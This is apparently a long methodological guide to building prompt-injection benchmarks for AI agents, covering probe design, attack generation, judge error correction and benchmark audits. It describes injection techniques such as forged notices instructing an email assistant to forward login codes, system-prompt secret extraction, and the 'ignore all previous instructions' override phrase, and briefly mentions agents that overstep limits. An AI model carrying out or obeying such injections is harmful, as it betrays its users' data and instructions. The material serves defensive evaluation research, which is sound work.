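Leaving out context-dependent tasks overrates defences that discard outside content or stop it from influencing the agent's plan. Such a defence will block many injections and still complete tasks that never needed the content, but it interferes with tasks that do. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of context-dependent task and matching attacks, and ran eight defences on it. None combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some of the defences that supervise an agent's actions cost up to three times the baseline, and some refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

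Chang and colleagues note that the full AgentPI dataset isn't public, so the mailbox team would have to write its own cases. One of its ten tasks might be to check the builder's invoice and, if it is overdue, ask the finance department to pay it. The assistant has to act on what the email says, so the team must decide what counts as an attack. An email that lies about the due date is fraud. It would fool a human assistant too, and an assistant that acts on it has still followed the user's rule. The email becomes an injection when it tells the assistant to request payment regardless of the due date.

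### Rules for a valid probe

The attacker's goal should be something the model would do if the user asked for it. Otherwise a refusal may have nothing to do with injection. A model that refuses to write malware when an email requests it would probably also refuse if its user asked, in which case the probe measures the model's training against harmful requests. Damianakis and Psounis found this problem in Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark in their collection, where 20 of the 24 templates were jailbreaks. The failed password requests in Alizadeh and colleagues' banking tests are also ambiguous, because a model might be reluctant to pass on a password whoever asks. Forwarding a message to a new address is a better goal, since an assistant would normally do it for its user.

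The user must also not have authorised the action, so the team should write down, for each user task, which actions and recipients the request permits and which parts of the outside content may influence them. The source of the text also matters. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email asking for details of a company's stock-market launch, which may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from anyone else. If the simulated mailbox doesn't show who works at the company, neither the assistant nor the team can tell which it is.

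It is hardest to decide what the user authorised when the attack stays on topic. If the user asks for a summary of an invoice, an injected instruction to advertise an unrelated product is plainly outside that request. An injected instruction to report a lower total is harder to classify, because the model still only summarises the invoice but gives a wrong figure. Both are valid probes, but the second works only if the team has recorded the correct total.

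Injected text must leave intact the information the user's task needs. AgentDojo's bill-paying case breaks this rule because the attack overwrites the bill. The team can add text beside the original content and check that someone could still complete the task. Trying to stop the user's task is still a legitimate attacker goal, as long as a resistant assistant could carry on. Some of AgentDojo's templates, for example, tell the agent to abandon the task. Chang and colleagues label such attacks by the attacker's intent, so a probe's label doesn't change when a weak model gives up halfway.

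Two further rules keep the grid's comparisons valid. First, the attacker in the threat model has to be able to write at the chosen entry point, which rules out the user's own sent mail. Second, the six texts within a scenario should have the same goal and appear in the same place. If the goal is login codes in the obfuscated probes but deleted messages in the social-engineering probes, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the family or the goal.

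### Hand-written, collected and machine-generated probes

Writing probes by hand gives the most control and can still achieve good coverage. In the PIAtlas comparison, 20 templates from an early paper by Greshake and colleagues use all six mechanisms. But people writing by hand tend to repeat what they already know. AgentDojo's 36 templates suit its scenarios well but lean heavily on one combination, a forged notice with a claim of authority.

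Collected attacks add ideas from people outside the team. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 distinct texts, far more than any team could write. But Chang and colleagues point out that they all belong to four attack scenarios, which fix the attacker's goals, so the texts vary much more in wording than in goals. Most of them also failed, and like AgentDojo's texts, they may be in the training data of the models under test.

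Language models can write probes to a specification. Chang and colleagues used one to write variants of 40 AgentDojo workspace cases. They asked for attacks that wait for a condition, stay on the user's topic and alter only the content of authorised actions, three properties that the originals seldom combine. An automatic labeller accepted 35 variants at the first attempt and the other five within three attempts. Seven of the 40 variants worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with none of the 40 original attacks.

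That result shows a generator can find gaps, but not how large they are. Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so the variants could only do as well or better. The generator could also rewrite the user's task along with the attack, so the attack text may not account for the whole difference.

A more powerful generator runs each text against a model and revises it after every failure. This takes too many runs for a large benchmark. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that two such searches over 420 cases could take up to 209,160 agent runs per defence, so they cut the number of cases to 40. They also had to use attacker models with the refusal training removed, since ordinary models often refuse to write injections.

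For 300 probes, combining human and model writing is feasible. A person writes one or two patterns for each family, a model adapts them to the 50 scenarios, and a person checks every result against the rules. The team can then draw a hundred texts at random from a public collection and try to place each one in the grid. Any text that doesn't fit indicates a missing family or entry point.

### Why counting attacks misleads

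ASB, another benchmark in the PIAtlas comparison, is the largest source of benchmark templates. It contributes 2,000, a hundred times as many as Greshake and colleagues' paper. But its templates use only two of the six mechanisms, making it one of the narrowest sources by that measure. They also reuse the same 400 tool names, with an average of five wordings per name.

He and colleagues give the clearest evidence that this matters in practice. Developers often harden a model by training it to resist attacks that have worked on it. He and colleagues ran two published attack-writing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice cases. PISmith broke 69% of the cases and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. They trained one copy of the model on each collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for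 completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. They then tested each copy on 40 cases from AgentDojo against three attacks not used in training. One was a fixed text that forges chat formatting, and the other two were automated attackers with about 250 attempts per case.

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with the most successful attack breaking 19 of the 40 cases, against 11 for the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and with supervised training, in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour. They also tested their own tool, part of the PIPETTE system. The last two columns show how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks broke.

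| Model | Tool | Successful attacks collected | Broken after reinforcement learning | Broken after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

The larger of the two older collections produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons. But in two of those three, the difference was only one or two cases out of 40, and only the gap between 11 and 19 is sizeable. Even that gap could be due to chance. If the two copies' results were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten when there was no real difference between them. Both copies faced the same 40 cases, so a case-by-case comparison might be more conclusive. PIPETTE's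 collections are the largest of all and produced the most resistant models, so a large collection does no harm in itself, but the number of attacks is a poor guide to what they cover.

He and colleagues attribute this to attack-writing tools reusing a trick once they find one that works. Both older tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

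PIPETTE groups attacks by technique instead. A language model reads each successful attack and writes a short explanation of how the text redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then looks for a small set of basic techniques, 32 in this study, from which it can rebuild all the explanations. For an explanation x and a matrix D whose columns are the techniques, it chooses the mixture γ that minimises

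½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

The first term is large when the mixture matches the explanation badly. The second is large when the mixture draws on many techniques, so the result usually combines only a few. An attack can therefore count as a blend of two known techniques rather than a new one.

To judge whether an attack is new, another model is given the closest known techniques and rates how fully they account for it. After rescaling, a score near 1 means the attack is familiar and a score near 0 means it is new. While collecting attacks, PIPETTE gives its attack writer a bonus for those that both succeed and score low.

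He and colleagues also tested their explanation by using the score to measure how well the techniques in each collection accounted for the forged-formatting attacks, which none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving early in the run, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that the older tools were repeating the same techniques. However, nobody has checked the rating model against human judgement, and PIPETTE's attack writer trained on that model's ratings. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only reason for the difference in robustness.

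A benchmark team can do much of this by hand. With 300 probes, two people can cover up the attacker's goal in each probe, write one sentence on how the text is meant to work, and group the sentences. Comparing the texts themselves is less reliable. Damianakis and Psounis clustered their templates with a language model instructed to attend to how a text is built, but each benchmark's house style affected the clusters more than the technique did. Two templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques ended up in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, against 15% for pairs picked at random.

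Duplicate probes distort a benchmark's score as well as its claim about coverage. Suppose one of six techniques always works on a model and the other five never do. With 50 probes for each technique, the model's ASR is 17%. If a generator adds 200 rewordings of the one that works, the ASR rises to 50%, though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, a benchmark can average within each technique before averaging across them, or cap the number of probes per technique. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques a test covered. A benchmark's documentation could include that number by default.

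### Keeping only the probes that broke one model

Many drafted probes will fail against every model, and running them costs money. A common way to filter them is to try them all on one reference model and keep those that succeed. This overrepresents the reference model's weaknesses and so biases the benchmark against it.

Suppose the team drafts 1,000 probes, of which 200 succeed against model R and 200 against model S, with 80 in common. Both models have an ASR of 20%. If the team keeps only the 200 probes that succeeded against R, the ASR becomes 100% for R and 40% for S. S then looks much safer than R, and the benchmark lacks the 120 probes that revealed weaknesses only in S.

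Randomness adds another distortion. If each probe succeeds against the reference model one time in ten, as with Model A in the earlier example, the filter keeps the probes that happened to succeed. Only about a tenth of them will succeed on a second run. The team should at least discard the results it used for selection and run the surviving probes again.

The 40 hard cases in PIPETTE are a selection of this type. They were chosen from a pool of 420, from cases in which at least one fixed attack had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE describes its results as a stress test on known weak spots, not an estimate of the success rate over the whole pool. It mainly uses the cases to compare defences on the same underlying model, which is much safer than using them to compare models. On the full pool, five fixed attacks succeeded on average 33% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 47%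 against GPT-OSS-20B, another open model. On the 40 selected cases, Qwen3-4B would look like the weaker of the two, because every case was selected from those in which a fixed attack had succeeded against it.

A panel of reference models reduces the bias. If the team keeps every probe that broke R or S, it has 320 probes and both models score 62.5%, which correctly puts them level again. But that score is still far above the true 20%, and a third model not used in the selection still has an advantage. If that model also falls for 200 of the drafts, but only 120 of those are among the 320, it scores 37.5%. The panel should therefore include models from several developers, and the team should compare panel members with outsiders only on probes that it didn't select this way. A random sample of the unfiltered drafts would work, and would also show how much the filter has inflated the scores.

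As another safeguard, the team holds out one of the six families, say scenario framing. It runs none of that family's probes on any model until the benchmark is finished, and it doesn't filter or reword them based on results. If the models rank in roughly the same order on this family as on the other five, the selection of probes probably hasn't determined the ranking. If the reference model does much better on the held-out family, the filter is the first thing to suspect, though models can also differ in which families they find hard. The training experiment by He and colleagues similarly took practice cases from one benchmark and test cases from another. The two benchmarks still overlapped, because they share tools for email and banking, and some attacker goals in both involve sending money to an attacker.

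The decision to drop probes that fail against every current model is separate and depends on item statistics. A few of these probes are worth keeping regardless, because a later model may be weaker in some respect than earlier ones.

### The same choices for a secret in the system prompt

The method also applies to other kinds of vulnerability. For example, a team might want to know how easily users can make a chatbot reveal a secret in its system prompt, such as a discount code that it should give only to staff. The attacker is now the user, so this is direct injection, and the main entry point is the user's message.

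Tensor Trust, an online game that Toyer and colleagues turned into a benchmark, usefully divides attackers' goals into two kinds. Each player writes instructions that make a model guard an imaginary bank account and grant access only to someone who gives the right code. Other players try to get in, either by getting the model to reveal the code or other parts of its instructions (*extraction*) or by making it grant access without the code (*hijacking*).

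Only extraction attacks test for secret disclosure. A model can keep the code secret and still open the account for anyone who argues well, or refuse to open it but reveal the code while explaining why. If the team combined both failures into one ASR, it couldn't tell from a change in the score which failure rate had changed. The team can set separate extraction goals for the exact code, part of it, and a disguised version, such as the code spelled backwards.

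The six families still apply. A user can claim to be the developer, forge a system message, ask for the code in another language or invent a story in which a character reads it out. The rules for probes, however, take on a different meaning. The secret should be a harmless string that the model would readily repeat if it weren't told to protect it. If the secret looks like a real password or private address, the model may withhold it out of general caution, and the test will overstate the system prompt's effect. The system prompt must state clearly who may have the secret, since a model that discloses an ordinary, unprotected instruction hasn't broken any rule. The test must also check that legitimate use still works and that staff who qualify for the discount can get it, because otherwise a chatbot that refuses everyone would get a perfect score.

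Attacks collected from a game like Tensor Trust also have selection bias. Players refine their attacks against whichever model runs the game, so the successful ones over-represent that model's weaknesses, even before anyone filters them.

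## Deciding whether an attack succeeded: evidence from checks against human judgement

The mailbox team has 300 probes and needs a rule for deciding which worked. A probe might tell the assistant to forward a login code to an outside address. The assistant could forward the code, forward the wrong message, leave an unsent draft, or warn the user and quote the attacker's email in the warning. Under the team's threat model, only forwarding the code is a success. A program that searched the log for the attacker's address would count all four outcomes as successes.

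### Four kinds of check

| Check | How it decides | Successes it misses | Failures it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Searches the reply or log for a given text | A login code in disguised form | A warning that quotes the attacker's email |
| Final state | Compares the mailbox before and after the run | Harm that leaves the mailbox unchanged, such as a false summary | A change that the user asked for |
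| Sequence of actions | Searches the log for particular tool calls | The same goal reached with a different tool | A call that forwards the wrong message |
| Judge | Reads the log and applies written criteria | An action buried in a long log | An action that the assistant announced but never took |

String matching works well for attacks that try to make the model output particular words. For the chatbot that guards a discount code, searching replies for the code finds every verbatim leak. String matching works poorly for agents, which do most of their harm through tool calls that the reply may not mention.

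A final-state check gives the best evidence that harm took place, provided it covers everything the attacker might touch. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Its checking programs inspect the computer before the harness shuts it down, and look for traces such as stolen files and altered credentials. Data can also leave without changing any file, so checking whether some of the attacks succeeded requires a record of network requests.

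Checks on the sequence of actions are easy to write when the user's task requires no tools. *Render Before Reading* includes the DirectInject test, in which the user asks for a summary of a document and the injected text contains an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as booking a flight. Any call to the target tool counts as a success, whatever its arguments, because the user's task doesn't require one. The same rule would fail for the mailbox assistant, which regularly forwards messages for its user, so its check has to compare the message and the recipient with what the user authorised.

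A language-model judge can assess goals that are hard to check by program, such as slanting a summary in the attacker's favour. But the attack could also manipulate the judge that reads it, so AgentDojo uses programs instead. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) confirms that adversarial text can manipulate such judges, and finds that their robustness depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

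Judges also do better on some questions than on others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared the verdicts of three language models with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 runs. The models agreed well with the annotators about file reads and damage to the environment, but they struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through long log files. The mailbox team should therefore ask its judge whether the assistant sent the code to a particular address, not whether the attack "took over" the assistant.

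Programs and judges also work well together. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android apps, applies a final-state check first and sends only the unresolved runs to a judge. A human expert reviewed 76 of those runs and agreed with the judge on 70. Most of the six disagreements were about whether the agent had read the injected text before it stopped. A harness can often log this directly, so the judge would not need to decide it.

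### Following, attempting and completing

An agent *follows* an injection when it adopts the attacker's goal, for example by announcing that it will forward the code. It *attempts* the action when it calls the tool, and *completes* it when the call has the effect the attacker wanted. An ASR can count any of these stages, and reports don't always make clear which.

*Render Before Reading* measured the gap between attempting a harmful action and completing it. The paper proposes a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, since models follow instructions in images less readily than instructions in text. It tested ten models on the same 130 AgentDojo scenarios, with and without the defence, and scored each run in two ways. *Strict* scoring is AgentDojo's own check, which requires the right arguments, so a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack.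 *Relaxed* scoring also counts attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete arguments.

Without the defence, relaxed scoring raised the ASR by at most 5.4 percentage points, from 90.0% to 95.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and made no difference for six of the ten models. With the defence, the largest increase was 6.2 points. The choice of scoring therefore rarely changes the overall result, but it can matter when the ASR is low. For GPT-5.4 mini with the defence, relaxed scoring raised the ASR from 7.7% (10 scenarios) to 12.3% (16 scenarios). The defence removed 74% of the successful attacks on this model by strict scoring, but 62% by relaxed scoring. One possible reason is that the model sometimes misreads details in the image. If it misreads an account number, the attack fails even though the model obeyed the attacker.

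The mailbox team's threat model counts only completed actions, so the strict score is its main result. The relaxed score belongs beside it as a warning, because an attacker whose first email produces a botched attempt can send another.

Under strict scoring, a model can also appear to resist attacks when it is only being indecisive. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strict ASR of zero with its default system prompt, but in the logs it often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore switched to a prompt stating that it had enough information to act, and a few attacks then succeeded.

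The gap between following an injected instruction and completing the attacker's task can be much larger. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* used GPT-5-mini to score how far an agent's first response showed an intention to pursue the attacker's goal. These scores guided an automated attacker, while AgentDojo's programs determined whether the attack succeeded. For Qwen3-4B, the published accuracy figures imply that GPT-5-mini predicted success in about 98% of cases and that the attack succeeded in about 51%. A small model may respond as if it will carry out the attacker's request and then fail to do so.

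### When a judge and a program disagree

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues scored the same 26,220 undefended attack runs twice, once with programs and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The average ASR across 19 models was 15.4% by program and 19.6% by judge, but the two scores differed far more for individual models. GPT-5.4 looks safer than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo by the judge's ASR (12.6% against 16.8%) but much less safe by the programs' ASR (19.6% against 7.5%).

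A judge's figure can be higher because the judge counts attempts that came to nothing. When the program's figure is higher, as for GPT-5.4, either the judge has missed successes or the program has flagged ordinary side effects of the user's task. A study with human annotators suggests that misses are at least part of the explanation. The annotators, who did not know the judge's verdicts, labelled 219 items. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

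κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The single judge had a kappa of only 0.53 with the human consensus and tended to miss successful attacks. A committee of three models from different developers had a kappa of 0.92. The judge-based ranking of models used the single judge, so it deserves less confidence than one might have from the number of runs alone.

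Even when judges agree with one another, they still need to be checked against human judgement. On a separate set of 2,996 runs, the three committee members agreed fairly well, with kappas of about 0.8. A team that saw only those figures would have had little reason to doubt GPT-4o-mini.

### How judge errors change the score

Two error rates are enough to work out what a judge does to an ASR. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Let a be the true success rate. Real successes then contribute TPR × a to the score. The remaining 1 − a of the runs are failures, and they contribute FPR × (1 − a). So

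expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can appear to differ. In their example, attacks on both models succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's runs correctly. On model A, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On model B, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the expected ASR is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and running more probes would make the gap look more certain without removing it.

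Real judges make different errors on different models. GPT-5-mini, the judge that scored intentions, detected every real success on both Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, but its published precision and accuracy imply an FPR of about 97% on Qwen3-4B and about 15% on GPT-5. Its precision, the share of counted successes that are real, was higher on Qwen3-4B (52% against 29%) only because so many attacks on that model succeed. A judge that called every run on Qwen3-4B a success would have had nearly the same precision. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from jailbreaking, in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful compliance. Errors also depend on the attack, since strings of odd characters can produce confused answers that judges wrongly count as successes.

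False positives inflate the measured ASR most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 2%. In 10,000 runs there are 100 real successes, of which the judge detects 90. It also counts 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. The measured ASR is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and 69% of the counted successes are false. A judge that is good enough for a model with an ASR of 50% may therefore be useless for a highly resistant one.

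Repeated attempts make this worse, because each one gives the judge another chance to err. The mailbox team counts the attack on a scenario as successful if any of ten emails succeeds. Even if no email ever succeeded, a judge with an FPR of 2% would produce a measured ASR of 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%, assuming its errors were independent. With a hundred emails, the measured ASR would be 87%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents the effect in jailbreak tests. One attack, which samples many variations of a request, would have ranked best in the comparison, but it had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. This adjustment removes false positives but does not add back the successes that a judge missed. The researchers recommend collecting several responses that the judge counts as successes for each goal, instead of stopping at the first. The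 mailbox team can do something similar by sending all ten emails every time and having a person read every scenario that the judge counts as lost.

### Correcting the score

If the team knows the two error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For both models A and B, this gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, the correct value. Epidemiologists have used this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval.

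The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the benchmark as in the *calibration set*, the sample of runs on which people measured those rates. To analyse the formula's accuracy, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that the two sets of runs are independent and that the TPR differs from the FPR. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

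The correction becomes unreliable well before that point. With GPT-5-mini's verdicts on Qwen3-4B, the difference between the two rates is only about 0.035, so an error of one percentage point in the measured ASR would shift the corrected rate by nearly 30 points. Even with a good judge, a low ASR can't be corrected reliably if the FPR is uncertain. Suppose the team estimated an FPR of 2% because the judge counted two of 100 failed runs as successes. The true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, so the corrected figure for a measured ASR of 2.9% could be about 3%, zero or even negative.

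Using one calibration set for several models saves labelling, but it can reverse a comparison between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the resulting bias. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

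Fiedler's results favour a different method, PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model:

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (judged rate in the full run − judged rate in the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge's verdicts are close to random, λ is near zero and the estimate is what the human raters found in their sample. On the biology questions, PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, which it estimated at 15 points. Fiedler concludes that with a judge this poor, evaluators should treat all the estimates with caution and make weaker claims. None of these studies tried the corrections on injection tests, where real successes may be much rarer than correct exam answers.

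### A validation study for the mailbox assistant

The team first needs a written rubric, because a judge's accuracy can't be measured until people agree on what counts as a success. The rubric should give a rule for each borderline case, such as an unsent draft, a message forwarded to a misspelled address, a code with a digit missing, half of a two-part goal, or an action that the user's request arguably permits. Raters can record whether the assistant followed, attempted or completed the attack, so that the team can calculate both strict and relaxed scores from one reading.

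Two people then label the runs without seeing the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the model's name. *PISmith* (2026), the paper behind one of the attack-writing tools in the previous section, used two such raters on 200 runs. They agreed with each other on every run and with the judge on 196. In the other four, the judge accepted what the raters considered a partial or ambiguous success, the kind of case a rubric should settle.

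*PISmith* reports a false positive rate (FPR) of no more than 2% for the judge, which is 4 divided by all 200 runs. The FPR in the formula divides by only the runs where the attack actually failed. If 50 of the 200 had failed, 4 errors would give an FPR of 8%.

Percent agreement can also mislead when one outcome is rare. If 2 attacks in 100 succeed, a judge that always answers "failed" agrees with the human raters 98% of the time, though its kappa is 0. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark of injections that spread between agents, reports 98% agreement between its judge and the human majority. That figure is much more reassuring if successes and failures were both common in the sample than if nearly all the runs had the same outcome. *ASPI* (2026) points out that, in its own results, two language models agreed perfectly in a condition where attacks almost never succeeded, so they had little to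 disagree about.

The three annotators in *ASPI* agreed fairly well on whether an attack had worked (kappa 0.78), but only moderately on how well the agent had served the user (0.51). When annotators disagree with each other, the question itself may be the problem, and no judge can closely match them all. The mailbox team should therefore measure utility with programs wherever it can.

The sample should include runs from every model and with both verdicts. A random sample of a resistant model's runs might contain no successes, and the team couldn't estimate the TPR from it. Sampling by verdict changes the proportion of runs with each verdict, so the team has to correct for this when it calculates the error rates.

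Suppose the judge counts 30 of a model's 300 runs as successes. The raters read all 30, along with 90 chosen at random from the other 270. They confirm 24 of the 30 and find 2 real successes among the 90. Each of those 90 runs represents three, so the judge probably missed about 6 successes. That makes about 30 real successes in total. The TPR is then 24/30 = 80%, and the FPR is 6/270 = 2.2%, since the judge wrongly counted 6 runs as successes. Without the weighting, the TPR would appear to be 24/26 = 92%.

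The measured ASR of 10% is right here only because 6 false positives cancel 6 misses. The errors may not cancel for the next model, so the team should repeat this check for each model and publish the error rates separately, broken down by attack family if there are enough labels. The number of misses is the least certain part of the calculation, since 2 successes in 90 runs are compatible with anything from 2 to nearly 20 in the full 270. Any extra hours would be best spent reading more of the runs that the judge passed as safe.

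The confidence interval for whichever estimate the team publishes has to reflect uncertainty about the judge as well as about the probes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written reviews of scientific papers, shows one way to do this. Its judge had detected 61 of 70 positive cases and correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative ones. The study randomly resampled its papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates consistent with those counts and using them to apply the correction. The mailbox team would resample whole scenarios instead of papers, because the six probes in a scenario share a task and a goal and tend to succeed or fail together.

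## Control runs that separate a model's weakness from a fault in the test

Even an accurate success check shows what happened in a run but not why. If the mailbox assistant forwards a login code, it may have followed the injected text, or the harness may have allowed it to do little else. If it doesn't forward the code, it may have resisted the attack, never opened the email, or been unable to forward anything. The team can tell these causes apart with control runs, which change only one part of a test case.

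Much can go wrong without such controls. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (October 2025), Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues tested their own defence on four public benchmarks, found faults in three, and repaired two.

### What the audit found

The most serious fault was in Agent Security Bench, the ASB of the PIAtlas comparison. ASB has the agent plan before it acts by splitting the user's request into at least two steps and picking tools for each from a list. One tool on the list belongs to the attacker, and the attack counts as a success if the agent calls it. But before the agent carries out its plan, ASB's software adds the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent picked it. In one example, a user asks a financial assistant to assess an investment, and the agent plans to use a market-data tool and then a portfolio tool. The software inserts a tool named LoanFraud into both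 steps, and the tool then appears in the log as if the agent had chosen it.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step and let the agent choose freely from the same list, which still included the attacker's tool. They report in their summary that the ASR of an undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. In their detailed results, however, the undefended figure is 67.50%, and 73.58% belongs to GPT-4o with a defence that puts special characters around tool outputs. Even from the lower starting point, about 86% of the apparent successes disappeared.

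| Model, no defence | ASR, original ASB | ASR, repaired ASB |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50% | 9.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58% | 52.92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92% | 10.75% |

GPT-4o went from the most vulnerable of the three models to the least, though it was only slightly less vulnerable than Qwen3 8B. A fault that inflated every score equally would at least have preserved the ranking.

Llama's remaining 53% may not all be weakness either. ASB's tools return the same canned answer whatever the agent asks, and its utility check only looks at whether the agent called the expected tools. Llama got a perfect utility score with no attack present, and the audit describes it calling every available tool at every step. A model that calls everything will also call the attacker's tool, with or without an injection. Running Llama on the same list with no injected text, and applying the attacker check,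 would show how much of the 53% comes from this habit. (The audit also states that ASB sets utility to zero whenever the agent calls the attacker's tool. That is hard to square with its own figures for Llama on the original benchmark, an ASR of 63% alongside a utility of 96%.)

In AgentDojo, two faults affected utility. One was the overwritten bill described earlier. The file no longer contained the bill's details, so after obeying the attacker, the agent had to ask the user for them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the attack text below an intact bill, the agent paid the attacker and then the bill. The other fault was overly strict checks. One Slack task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, and the check required Alice's inbox to grow by exactly one message. An agent that sent the summary but also sent Alice a message for the attacker therefore failed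 the user task.

The repairs raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%. Its ASR stayed at about 34% and its benign utility at a little over 80%, as one would expect if the repairs changed the scoring of the user's task and not the agent's susceptibility. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 47% to 58% and Qwen3 8B from 26% to 34%. (Anyone reusing the repaired scores should be wary of those for Qwen3 32B. Several of its workspace results match GPT-4o's to the second decimal place, which looks like a copying error.)

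Part of that increase comes from a change in what is measured, rather than from fixing mistakes. AgentDojo defines utility under attack to exclude runs with adversarial side effects, so the strict Slack check might be correct under that definition. But the definition also means that no run can count as both a successful attack and a completed user task, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100%. For GPT-4o on Slack they added up to 126% before the repairs, so at least a quarter of the runs counted as both. The original checks evidently applied the definition in some tasks and not in others. The repaired checks measure whether the user got what they asked for, even if the attacker did too, which is a reasonable thing to measure.

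The repairs also changed a conclusion about the audit's main defence, the Sanitizer, a second language model that rewrites each tool output to remove any injections it finds. On the original AgentDojo, the Sanitizer appeared to raise GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 68%. On the repaired version, utility was 72.2% without it and 72.6% with it.

InjecAgent, the third benchmark, replays fixed tool outputs and records only whether the agent obeys the injection. It doesn't measure utility, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score. One defence in the study, a small classifier that screens tool outputs for injections, cut GPT-4o's ASR on InjecAgent from 8.3% to 3.1% for the basic attacks and from 3.8% to zero for the "enhanced" ones. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-stealing attacks, the classifier also cut the ASR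 to zero, but benign utility fell from 52% to 7%.

InjecAgent's enhanced attacks add an emphatic order to ignore all previous instructions. They worked less often than the basic attacks on GPT-4o (3.8% versus 8.3%), possibly because developers have trained recent models to ignore such blatant wording, but more often on Llama 3.3 70B (93.0% versus 69.3%). A team therefore can't know which version works better on a given model without running both.

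Bhagwatkar and colleagues offer five guidelines for future benchmarks:

- Don't force tools on the agent or override its plans.
- Insert the attack without overwriting anything the user's task needs.
- Judge the user's task by whether the agent achieved its purpose, including the order of tool calls and partial success.
- Report benign utility, utility under attack and ASR together.
- Include stronger attacks that adapt to the defence, such as the three-stage attack they built themselves.

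They also advise against using ASB or InjecAgent figures in future work, and recommend their repaired version of AgentDojo. They have a stake in this argument because the Sanitizer scores almost perfectly on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which they explain partly by the weakness of the benchmarks. But readers can check the faults themselves, because they published the corrected versions. The AgentDojo repair also removed an apparent advantage of their defence, which makes their argument more credible.

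### Controls for the mailbox assistant

The mailbox team can look for faults of this kind before it publishes anything.

| Control run | Result if the test is sound | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The user task with no injection | The task succeeds and the attacker check finds nothing | The attacker check counts ordinary work, or the agent can't do the task |
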